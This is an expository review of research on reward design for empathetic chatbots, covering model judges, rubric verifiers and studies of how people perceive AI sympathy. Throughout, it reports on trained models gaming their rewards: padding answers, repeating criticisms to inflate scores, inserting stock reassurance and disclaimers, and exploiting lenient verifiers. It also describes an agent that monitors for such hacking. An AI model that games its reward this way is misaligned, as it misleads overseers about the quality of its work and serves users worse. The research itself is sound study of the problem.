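Trained models that didn't write down their thoughts tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", even though their scores had risen more than fourfold. The simulated users evidently scored such stock reassurance well enough for it to survive the training. In a separate assessment, though, a model judge rated the non-thinking version in the table higher than its thinking counterpart for practical suggestions.

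When it wrote out its thoughts, the model used strategies classed as "deep empathy" about eight times as often by the end of training. That category includes inferring what a user hasn't said, but also restating the user's problem, as GPT-2's echo did, and telling a story about oneself, which Concannon and Tomalin would call a credibility fallacy in a chatbot. So the increase doesn't show how much of the new behaviour was real understanding. Length seems to explain less of the improvement in score here than in Echo-N1, because this model's replies grew longer only after most of that improvement.

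When Wang and colleagues trained another model with a more demanding simulated user, it scored only 44.7 on the demanding test, against 59.6 for the model trained with the ordinary user. A stricter user can keep stock phrases from scoring well, but Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

### Profiles and changing priorities

Simulated users want different things, and a reward can also explicitly account for those differences. *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds training conversations around 671 anonymized profiles from an online personality forum. The model writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning, an emotion label and a reply. The reward gives equal weight to correct formatting of these four parts, a correct emotion label, and a model judge's rating of the reply. The judge rates relevance, fluency,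 empathy, safety and whether the reply keeps to a suitable persona.

The results for one 7-billion-parameter model separate the effect of this reward from that of ordinary fine-tuning:

| Version | Correct emotion label | Empathy (1–5) | Persona consistency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.54% | 2.588 | 3.750 |
| Fine-tuned only | 66.41% | 3.736 | 4.390 |
| Kardia-R1 | 66.53% | 3.786 | 4.638 |
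| General preference reward instead | 44.90% | 3.100 | 4.117 |

Reinforcement learning contributed only 0.05 of Kardia-R1's 1.20-point gain in empathy, though it made a larger difference to persona consistency. A different model graded the final replies, but it used the same five headings as the reward, so the test favoured whatever the training had targeted. Three psychology experts also preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to a specialised system in blind comparisons of 160 cases. They didn't compare it with the version that had only been fine-tuned, so their preferences don't measure what the reward added.

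The last row shows that off-the-shelf rewards can make models worse. Yuan and colleagues replaced their reward with a model that was trained on general human preferences and had topped a leaderboard for reward models. Empathy fell well below the fine-tuned version's level for three of the four models they tested. It barely changed for the fourth, but that model became much worse at labelling emotions.

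A fixed reward also can't adjust as people's needs change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* uses shifting weights to address this. Suppose a reward gives affective support a weight of 0.6 in the daughter's first turn and 0.2 in her fourth, while the weight for proactive help rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A reply that offers only sympathy, and gets full marks for it, would score 0.6 at first and 0.2 later, while the tip about the pharmacist's tablet box would go from 0.1 to 0.5. A chatbot trained on this reward would have less incentive to keep sympathizing on every turn.

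The changing weights don't help with the first turn, when sympathy carries the most weight and a stock phrase may score as high for it as a specific one. They also make the reward depend on an estimate of what the user needs. If repeated questions about feelings kept the daughter talking about her distress, a program might estimate that she still needed sympathy and keep rewarding it.

### When more components help

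The weights on paper can be a poor guide to what a combined reward encourages. During Kardia-R1's training, the policy writes eight replies to the same message, and the update depends on how each reply's reward *r* compares with the average:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation

If all eight replies are formatted correctly, the formatting component adds the same amount to each and drops out of the calculation. The emotion label scores either 0 or 1, while the judge's rating can also fall in between. Suppose one reply has the right label and a rating of 0.7, and another has the wrong label and a rating of 0.9. With equal weights, the first receives (1 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.90 and the second (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63. A correctly formatted reply with the right label can never receive a lower reward than one with the wrong label, even if the second reply is much better for the user.

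Adding components also causes problems when a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, as in the reward Zhang and Ive used. Multiplying them prevents this. Echo-N1 trained its generative judge with a reward that multiplied a score for the correct verdict, 0 or 1, by a score for the quality of the reasoning. A wrong verdict therefore scored zero however well it was argued, and a correct verdict with poor reasoning scored low. The judge's accuracy on new examples kept improving with the reasoning score, but without it the reward quickly levelled off and accuracy declined.

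That component helped because it measured something the verdict had left out. None of the five components in the GPT-2 study measured practical help, and the results roughly reflect this. The judge's scores for understanding, relevance and emotional validation rose by about 0.1, while its scores for practical helpfulness hardly changed. These differences are only suggestive, because they are small and come from 100 samples. Adding components can also do harm, as it did in *AffectGPT-R1*.

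Zhang and Ive could have added a sixth component for practical suggestions, and the model would probably have made more of them. To reward only good suggestions, the component would need to distinguish advice that fits the user's situation from advice that only sounds practical.

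## Model judges and rubrics that reward added content

A language model that reads the whole conversation can at least try to distinguish advice that fits the conversation from advice that only sounds practical. A developer can also give this judge instructions that a word list can't express, such as not giving high scores to replies that are merely polite.

### Marking politeness down

*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with that instruction to test a chatbot system for ethically difficult conversations. Before each reply, the system describes the user's emotion and the ethical risk, then plans a strategy. The judge, GPT-4o, graded every reply from 1 to 10 and justified each grade in at most 30 words. The empathy prompt assigns 1 to 3 to cold or robotic replies and 4 to 6 to replies that recognize an emotion but express little empathy. A grade of 7 or more requires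 added value such as warmth, attunement or reassurance.

In one published example, a user wanted to report a former stepdaughter to the police and explained only that they were tired of her. Plain GPT-4o replied that it was sorry to hear this and that the situation sounded challenging. The judge gave GPT-4o's side of the conversation a 6 for empathy, in line with the rule's purpose.

A version of the system built on a small Llama model earned an 8 in the same scenario. Its three replies opened with "I can sense your concern", "I sense that you're feeling drained and frustrated" and "I sense that you're feeling determined". The last one also asked what was driving the decision, which the user had already declined to explain. The judge still praised the replies for their attunement. Like the student essays with a blank for the topic, this opening fits any conversation once the system fills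 in an emotion. At least in this example, the rule kept the plain stock phrase below 7 but did not do the same for a stock phrase with an emotion filled in.

With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the system averaged 7.35 for empathy, against 6.99 for GPT-4o alone and 6.98 when Deng and colleagues removed the step that describes the user's emotion. A judge that gives credit for naming emotions would produce this pattern, but describing the emotion could also help the system write a better reply. Human annotators preferred the full system to plain GPT-4o in 70% of conversations and plain GPT-4o in 20%. They voted on emotional and ethical quality together, so their votes can't be used to check the empathy score alone.

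Relevance has a separate grade, so a warm reply that misses the point may lose marks only there.

### Agreement with human ratings

Early results for model judges were poor. In *Scoring with Large Language Models*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models to rate replies as bad, okay or good. People had rated 59% of the original 6,000 replies as good, so the researchers tested the models on equal numbers of each rating. The models matched the human rating 38.5% to 46.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Fine-tuning the best model, GPT-4o mini, on human ratings raised its accuracy to 54.7%. A simple classifier that received only a numerical representation of the text reached 42.7%, compared with 38.8% for GPT-4o.

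Kumar and colleagues got much better agreement a year later. Their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a stronger model, and its prompt explained each rating scheme and included three examples with expert scores. The prompt Xie and colleagues used to compare the four models was little more than a request for a number. Kumar and colleagues also used a statistic that penalizes near misses less. It squares the size of each disagreement, so rating a 5 as a 4 counts as 1 and rating it as a 2 counts as 9, whereas plain accuracy treats both as equally wrong.

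On this measure, the median agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.60. Pairs of experts had a median of 0.58, and crowdworkers reached only 0.33 with the experts. The judge wasn't necessarily better than an expert, because the researchers compared it with the middle of three expert ratings, which is steadier than any one person's. Its agreement also varied widely between qualities:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Between experts |
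|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to elaborate | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The judge was best at detecting questions and worst at detecting dismissal, which is easy to miss because it can sound friendly. The experts counted "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive, since it treats one person's trouble as everybody's. A reward based on this judge would do little to discourage such replies.

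In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), co-author Matthew Groh says the judges succeed because their training data contains many attempts at support, from which they have learned "the grammar and idioms of empathic expression". This explanation is plausible but also a reason for caution, because idioms are surface features that a policy can learn to produce. Groh separately warns about over-validation, such as telling someone "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you", and thinks models still need to learn from experts when to confront people.

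People wrote all the supportive messages in the study, so the results don't show how well the judge would work as a reward. Agreement with experts also doesn't guarantee that a reply helped. The people seeking support rated the replies on nine qualities, and on six of them their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (a median of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness may have inflated the ratings from both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support.

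### Training against a small judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line in everyday conversations, using a judge to score its predictions. The judge, which was the same model before training, compared each predicted line with the one a person had written. It gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the information in the person's line.

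The reward rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the policy wrote out its reasoning first. Two people then compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

| Model | Win rate against the human line |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% |
| Trained on the judge's scores, with or without reasoning | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on the human lines | 47.25% |
| Trained to reason in ways that make the human line more probable | 49.75% |

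The judge-trained policies wrote very long replies, needlessly reaffirmed details of the conversation and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. They also repeated recent lines word for word and put several possible answers in parentheses. These habits make sense given the reward, because a reply that covers several possibilities is more likely to include whatever the person said, and the points for completeness did not penalize extra material. The replies were also excessively accommodating and polite, although neither of the judge's criteria mentioned empathy or warmth.

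Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a measure of length to the reward, but the policy learned new exploits. All the exploits were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that would have cost too much to use in training.

When choosing the judge, the researchers dropped two criteria, style and intention, because even Claude's scores on them correlated with human ratings at only about 0.35. On the two remaining criteria, Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at above 0.5, and the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. But these correlations don't guarantee that the small judge agrees with people. If both were 0.6, the correlation between its scores and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. The researchers also ran these checks on ordinary dialogue, which contained few of the oddities that training later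 produced.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour while training a critic, a model that criticizes two replies and then picks the better one. They had found that existing models often picked the right reply for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's criticisms were flawed in about 26% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in about 34%. The researchers therefore also rewarded their critic for making the same criticisms as human reviewers.

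At first, the critic's reward for criticisms measured only recall, so wrong or trivial criticisms did not lower it. The critic learned to write far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The reward was then changed to F1, but late in training the critic began to repeat identical criticisms. Its answers became extremely long and its reward for criticisms rose, while its verdicts got worse.

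Repeating a point can raise F1, which is meant to discourage padding, if the grading model counts each copy. Suppose human reviewers made four criticisms, and the critic writes five, of which two match. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. If the critic repeats one of the matching points three more times, five of its eight points match. Precision rises to 0.63 and F1 to 0.56. The researchers gave the reward only when similarity exceeded 0.5, so the repetition would earn the critic a reward it would otherwise have missed. They told the grading model to check for repeated arguments first, a fix similar to BLEU's clipping.

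### From a checklist to a reward

A developer can make a judge's task more precise by replacing "how empathetic is this?" with a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, give the formula for turning the judge's answers into a reward. Each criterion has a weight *w*, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The judge, which they call a verifier, decides whether each criterion holds. Then

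reward = [sum of *w* for desirable criteria that hold + sum of |*w*| for faults that are absent] / [sum of |*w*| for all criteria].

An invented rubric for the daughter's message shows how this works.

| Criterion | Weight | Stock reply | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's distress | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers reassurance | 2 | Yes | No |
| Invites the user to say more | 2 | Yes | Yes |
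| Suggests a way to manage the pills | 2 | No | No |
| Criticizes the user | −1 | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Having a verifier check each criterion is better than counting words. A competent verifier would reject "I don't understand how you feel" as an acknowledgment and accept a wording that no manager had anticipated. Each criterion counts only once, so four copies of the stock reply still score 0.8.

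The first four items are presence-based criteria, which a reply satisfies by containing something. They resemble keywords matched by meaning instead of spelling. Adding a sentence can satisfy another of them but will rarely undo one already satisfied. The stock reply would earn a perfect score if it also included the tip about the pharmacist's tablet box. Only the last item, an absence-based criterion, rewards the policy for leaving something out, and it accounts for a tenth of the reward.

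The policy usually doesn't have access to the rubric during training. Training can therefore favor responses that include common rubric items, such as sympathy, reassurance or advice to consult a professional, whether or not the current rubric rewards them.

### A weak verifier and a strong one

Rubric scores can rise because the policy has improved, because the verifier is making mistakes, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these possibilities by having three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to the same answers. This panel was not used in training, so any gap between its scores and the verifier's comes from the verifier.

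The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They did this once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. None of the questions tested empathy, but the reward has the same form as in the daughter's example.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated

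exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

If the verifier credits criteria worth 20 points that it didn't credit at the previous check, and the whole panel rejects 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
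| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate in medicine. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.316.

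Some of the rise in the exploitation rate might have happened even if the policy got no better at exploiting the verifier, because mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements run out. But the policy was still being trained on undeserved reward.

An ordinary accuracy test on existing answers showed a gap of only four to six points between the weak and strong verifiers. Measured against labels from medical and science experts, the weak verifier scored 76.3 out of 100 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong one and the panel members scored about 80 in both. Yet the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving, while the one trained with the weak verifier got worse.

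Mahmoud and colleagues then had a language model sort 53,447 mistaken credits into three types. The examples here apply these types to the daughter's case.

| Type of mistake | Share | What a verifier might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a criterion | 36.0% | "You must be exhausted", when the reply must name her exhaustion and connect it to the arguments |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Caring for a parent is hard", when the reply must say that shouting doesn't make her a bad daughter |
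| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Do you want to talk about it?", when the reply must ask about the doses |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. All three favour vague language, because a lenient verifier can credit a stock phrase that touches on many subjects with specific details it doesn't contain.

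Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had it write ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. Their measure rises as this gap shrinks, which happens as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak verifier, the measure peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward never indicated that training should stop. The method treats answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

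### Good verification of an incomplete rubric

To test the rubrics, the researchers had the same panel compare how the original model and the model trained with the strong verifier answered 500 medical questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without rubrics also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

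| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the contents of the rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence-based criteria to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

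Criteria that called for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, gained most. The answers met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet the judges' safety rating fell slightly. Criteria that required a particular fact, which varies from question to question, gained only 12.5 points. This would be expected of a policy that isn't given the rubric, since the same disclaimer fits thousands of medical questions. "You are not alone" would be similarly useful to a policy trained on empathy rubrics.

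The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to have more incorrect statements (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher proportion of incorrect statements (−0.01). A patient may still be worse off with two errors in a long answer than with one in a short answer.

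The instructions account for some of the reversal in the judges' preferences. Judges working without a rubric had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that the training had produced. On HealthBench's questions, the judges favored the original model much less strongly, preferring it in about 57% of the cases with a clear winner.

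The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about presence-based criteria is correlational, since they didn't retrain the policy with different weights to see whether the answers improved. The language models on the panel may share blind spots with the verifiers. Each combination of verifier and subject had only one training run, so chance could have affected the results. The researchers suggest reweighting the criteria or adding ones aimed at particular faults. A 2026 method called rubric dropout also aims to reduce this kind of reward hacking.

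### Planting a known bias

Researchers studying an ordinary judge can't easily tell which of its biases a policy has exploited. Model judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own quality, often all at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding one known bias to a judge and watching what happened. Their test environment, called CHERRL, calculates

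reward = clean score + 0.5 × *b*,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and *b* is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. Hacking shows up as a growing gap between the reward and the clean score.

The researchers planted four biases in separate runs, favouring particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer within the answer. They tested each bias on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions from HealthBench, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. The policy never adopted the favoured feature in the other two, which were blessings in instruction-following and format in medicine. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely in those settings for training to reinforce them.

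For the other runs, they compared the start of hacking with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one.

| Planted bias | Task | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medicine | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medicine | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
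| Format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medicine | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature earlier if it was more closely associated with good answers. Training that reinforces good answers also reinforces whatever accompanies them. There were only six runs, but the pattern is worrying for empathy scores because caring phrases often accompany good replies. In the earlier invented example, 40% of attentive writers and 10% of inattentive ones used such a phrase, which gives an odds ratio of 6. If the pattern holds at that ratio, a policy would learn to use the phrase very quickly.

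After that, habits spread faster if the policy could produce them easily. When asked, the untrained model produced a blessing 98.7% of the time but the required format only 66% of the time, and the format was the only habit that spread slowly. Stock phrases are about as easy to write as blessings.

The blessings also displaced useful content, or at least kept the model from learning as much. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for blessings raised it only to 43.2. The loss did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, where the two versions scored 10.6 and 10.7.

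Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find when hacking began from training logs. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but had no information about the planted bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began. The better of two versions detected hacking in all six runs and missed the starting points by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the habit emerged so gradually that the researchers' estimates of its start ranged from step 301 to step 443. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs, because a habit such as ending answers with a blessing looks harmless in a single answer and is visible only in comparison with earlier ones.

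Each run contained a single planted bias, but a real judge has several that can overlap. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm when a model had simply learned to write better.

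## Whether formulaic replies serve people worse

A phrase that looks harmless in a single answer may really be harmless, or even welcome, which is an objection to much of the criticism of empathy scores. If the daughter finds "I'm so sorry to hear that" comforting, a score that rewards the phrase rewards something she values. People also use set phrases at funerals, and few mourners complain that "I'm sorry for your loss" is unoriginal. A chatbot that learned stock phrases because they raised its score may also have learned what people like.

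### A template that readers like

Readers tend to like chatbots' sympathy. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, took 101 Reddit posts about relationships, work, travel and mental health. They asked 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field to answer as a close friend would, and had three language models answer the same posts. Five hundred raters, who didn't know who had written each reply, scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5. The human replies averaged 3.71 and the models' 4.14 to 4.20.

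Length doesn't explain this result. GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the human replies, and Llama 3.1 scored 4.14 with only 147. Length is a more serious problem for a well-known 2023 study of medical questions, in which health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. The chatbot's median answer was 211 words and the physicians' was 52, according to Quartz.

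To find out what the models were doing, Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled each phrase with an empathy tactic, meaning its job in a supportive reply. Seven of the ten tactics they identified have a letter in the template described below.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
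| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal | R | "That was out of your control" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Self-disclosure | none | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | none | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| Questioning | none | "How are you feeling?" |

Each reply becomes a string of letters, with immediate repeats merged. The researchers then looked for a pattern that would fit as many replies as possible. It begins:

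`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

Brackets list alternatives, a question mark makes an item optional, and a plus sign allows one or more items from the list in any order. A matching reply may open with an expression of emotion. It then paraphrases or validates, may add some emotion or encouragement, and then gives advice, information or more paraphrasing. The full template adds two more rounds of reassurance followed by advice, but a reply that ends after any complete stage still matches.

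Suppose a chatbot tells the daughter: "I'm so sorry. You've argued twice about his pills on his first day home. Anyone would be short-tempered after that. A pharmacist can sort his tablets into a box with a section for each dose." The sentences are labelled X, P, V and A, and the template covers the whole reply. A reply can therefore fit the template and still be specific and useful. The earlier stock reply doesn't fit, even though it is made up entirely of stock phrases. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is an X, and a rater would probably label "I understand how you feel" and "You are not alone" as V, but the offer to talk isn't advice, information or paraphrasing.

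Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the template on a second set of replies from newer versions of the models and from the most popular Reddit comments of at least 100 words on 1,000 posts. Together, the two sets contain 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones.

| Writers | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| Models, first set | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| People with psychology backgrounds | 40% | 82% |
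| Models, second set | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Popular Reddit comments | 6% | 90% |

Part of the gap between models and people depends on which people wrote the replies. The psychology graduates matched the template more than six times as often as the Reddit commenters. The template also has no place for self-disclosure, which appeared in 68.2% of the Reddit comments, so a comment that opens with "I went through this with my mother" fails to match from the start. The models in the first set never disclosed anything about themselves. All the models worked from one short prompt, and a different prompt might have produced more variety. Still, three model families followed much the same order in most of their replies, even on posts not used to build the template.

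The researchers call their study "descriptive, rather than prescriptive" and don't endorse the template. They think training may have taught the models an effective way to express empathy. But the ratings compared one writer with another, not templated replies with untemplated ones, so they don't establish that the template earned the higher scores. Each rater also saw only four to eight replies, by a mix of writers, and the researchers expect the pattern to become noticeable only after several interactions.

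### Repetition over a conversation

In longer conversations, chatbots repeat themselves more than people do. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured "stickiness", the probability that a tactic used in one reply appears again in the next. It was 0.27 for people in 50 supportive conversations and 0.50 to 0.56 for three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) in 322 conversations with real users. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same result for people and chatbots, so it would not have shown this difference.

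Longer replies could account for some of this gap. The human supporters wrote about 21 words per reply and used two of the ten tactics. Someone choosing two at random each time would repeat any given tactic 20% of the time. A chatbot choosing five at random would repeat it 50% of the time, even with no tendency to repeat itself. Zhan and colleagues partly address this by checking how often a tactic appears when the previous reply did not contain it. Whether the previous reply contained the tactic made little difference for people but a large difference for chatbots. The chatbots do seem to get stuck repeating tactics, though the raw figures probably exaggerate how much worse they are than people.

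It is less clear whether users mind repetition. Users rated their experience after 69 of the conversations, and those whose chatbot repeated tactics more were less willing to use it again, with a correlation of −0.287 (*p* = 0.017). This was the only significant result among eight tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would come out this strong about 13% of the time. The other three correlations between repetition and satisfaction were also negative, so the finding is worth following up, but it doesn't establish that repetition put people off. Someone with a hard problem might both get repetitive replies and leave dissatisfied.

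Zhan and colleagues then trained two small models to vary their tactics, using a method called MINT. One part of the reward is a quality score from a model trained on preferences about counselling replies. The other part measures how far the mix of tactics in a new reply differs from the mix in the previous one:

novelty = sum over the ten tactics of *Q*(*k*) × log[*Q*(*k*) / *P*(*k*)]

Here *Q*(*k*) is the share of tactic *k* in the new reply and *P*(*k*) is its share in the previous one. The program adds 0.1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero, and caps the result at 5. Suppose the previous reply had one sentence of validation and one of advice. A new reply with the same two tactics has a novelty of 0. Replacing the advice with a question raises the novelty to 0.80, and also replacing the validation with reappraisal raises it to 1.60.

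The results for the larger model, which has 4 billion parameters, separate the effects of the two parts:

| Version | Empathy (1–5) | Tactics per reply | Stickiness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 75 |
| Quality reward only | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 205 |
| Quality and novelty (MINT) | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 170 |
| Human supporters | 2.90 | 1.97 | 0.27 | 21 |

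Training on quality alone made the model more repetitive, as one might expect if the score favours replies that include a little of every tactic. Adding novelty reduced repetition to well below its original level without lowering the empathy score. In the smaller model, MINT only brought repetition back to its original level. A third version, rewarded for variety within each reply instead, used almost nine tactics per reply, repeated most of them in the next turn, and received a lower empathy score than the untrained model.

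The paper reports that MINT improved empathy by 25.3% on average across the two models. Most of this gain came from the quality reward, since novelty added only 0.05 points for the larger model and 0.12 for the smaller one. A language model produced the empathy scores, and such models tend to score long answers higher. In an earlier test, its scores matched experts' scores about as closely as the experts' scores matched one another, but that test used short replies written by people. No people rated MINT's replies for empathy, so it is unknown whether users would notice the improvement.

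A chatbot can also produce novel replies without paying any attention to the user. "I'm so sorry", "You're so strong" and "It wasn't your fault" belong to three different tactics, and it could rotate through them with anyone. The quality score would have to detect this.

### Readers, participants and recipients

Most of the favourable evidence comes from outside readers, who judge replies to someone else's problem. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 such readers. The readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when trained crisis responders had written the human replies and even when labels identified each reply as AI or human. Quartz objects that raters in this kind of study have no stake in the answers and may be satisfied by anything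 that sounds caring and complete.

People who took part in the conversations themselves gave more mixed ratings. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 155 online conversations about news articles, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between two people. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, with instructions to act like a highly empathetic person and write at most two sentences at a time. Participants rated the chatbots higher for conversation quality but lower for "genuine empathy", with averages of 4.04 for chatbots and 5.42 for people on a scale from 1 to 7.

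The chatbot's messages were labeled "Bot:", so knowing they were talking to a chatbot may explain much of the gap in participants' ratings. The word "genuine" also invites doubt about a program. Participants rated chatbots closer to people on understanding their point of view (2.33 for chatbots and 2.66 for people, on a scale from 0 to 4) than on sharing their emotions (1.62 and 2.37).

Liu and colleagues also ran several automated scores on the same conversations, and none tracked the participants' ratings well. The EPITOME classifier for emotional reactions scored chatbots higher than people on average, whereas participants rated people higher. The classifier for interpretations scored people higher overall, but chatbot conversations with more interpretation tended to get lower empathy ratings from participants (a correlation of −0.19). Scores from a model based on word frequencies did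 not differ between chatbots and people. GPT-4o scored chatbots lower than people, as participants had, even though its prompt did not identify the chatbots, but its scores for individual speakers had a correlation of only 0.07 with participants' ratings. A developer who tuned a chatbot on any of these scores would have little reason to expect users to notice more empathy.

A third group, besides outside readers and conversation partners, is people who receive a reply about their own situation. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a person or ChatGPT would respond to them, then rated the response. The labels always gave the response's true source. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit a father who had just died. In the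 fourth, they described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them.

| Study | Situations | Human writers | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Student assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | Student assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Imagined | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
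| 4 | Participants' own | Members of an online panel | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the first study combine six judgments of quality, and the ratings in the other studies measure empathy. Participants also felt more heard by the AI in the last three studies. Yet in every study they chose the human more often than not. Wenger and colleagues call this contrast the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The preference for people is moderate, and about a quarter of participants in the fourth study chose AI for most of their situations. This preference may also reflect a general reluctance to rely on machines. The ratings, however, are biased in the AI's favor, because people rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one.

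Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, although writing them took no emotional effort. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathetic, and this link was stronger for human writers in two of the studies. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that frequent users of AI weren't noticeably more willing to choose it for empathy. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available, a situation these studies didn't test.

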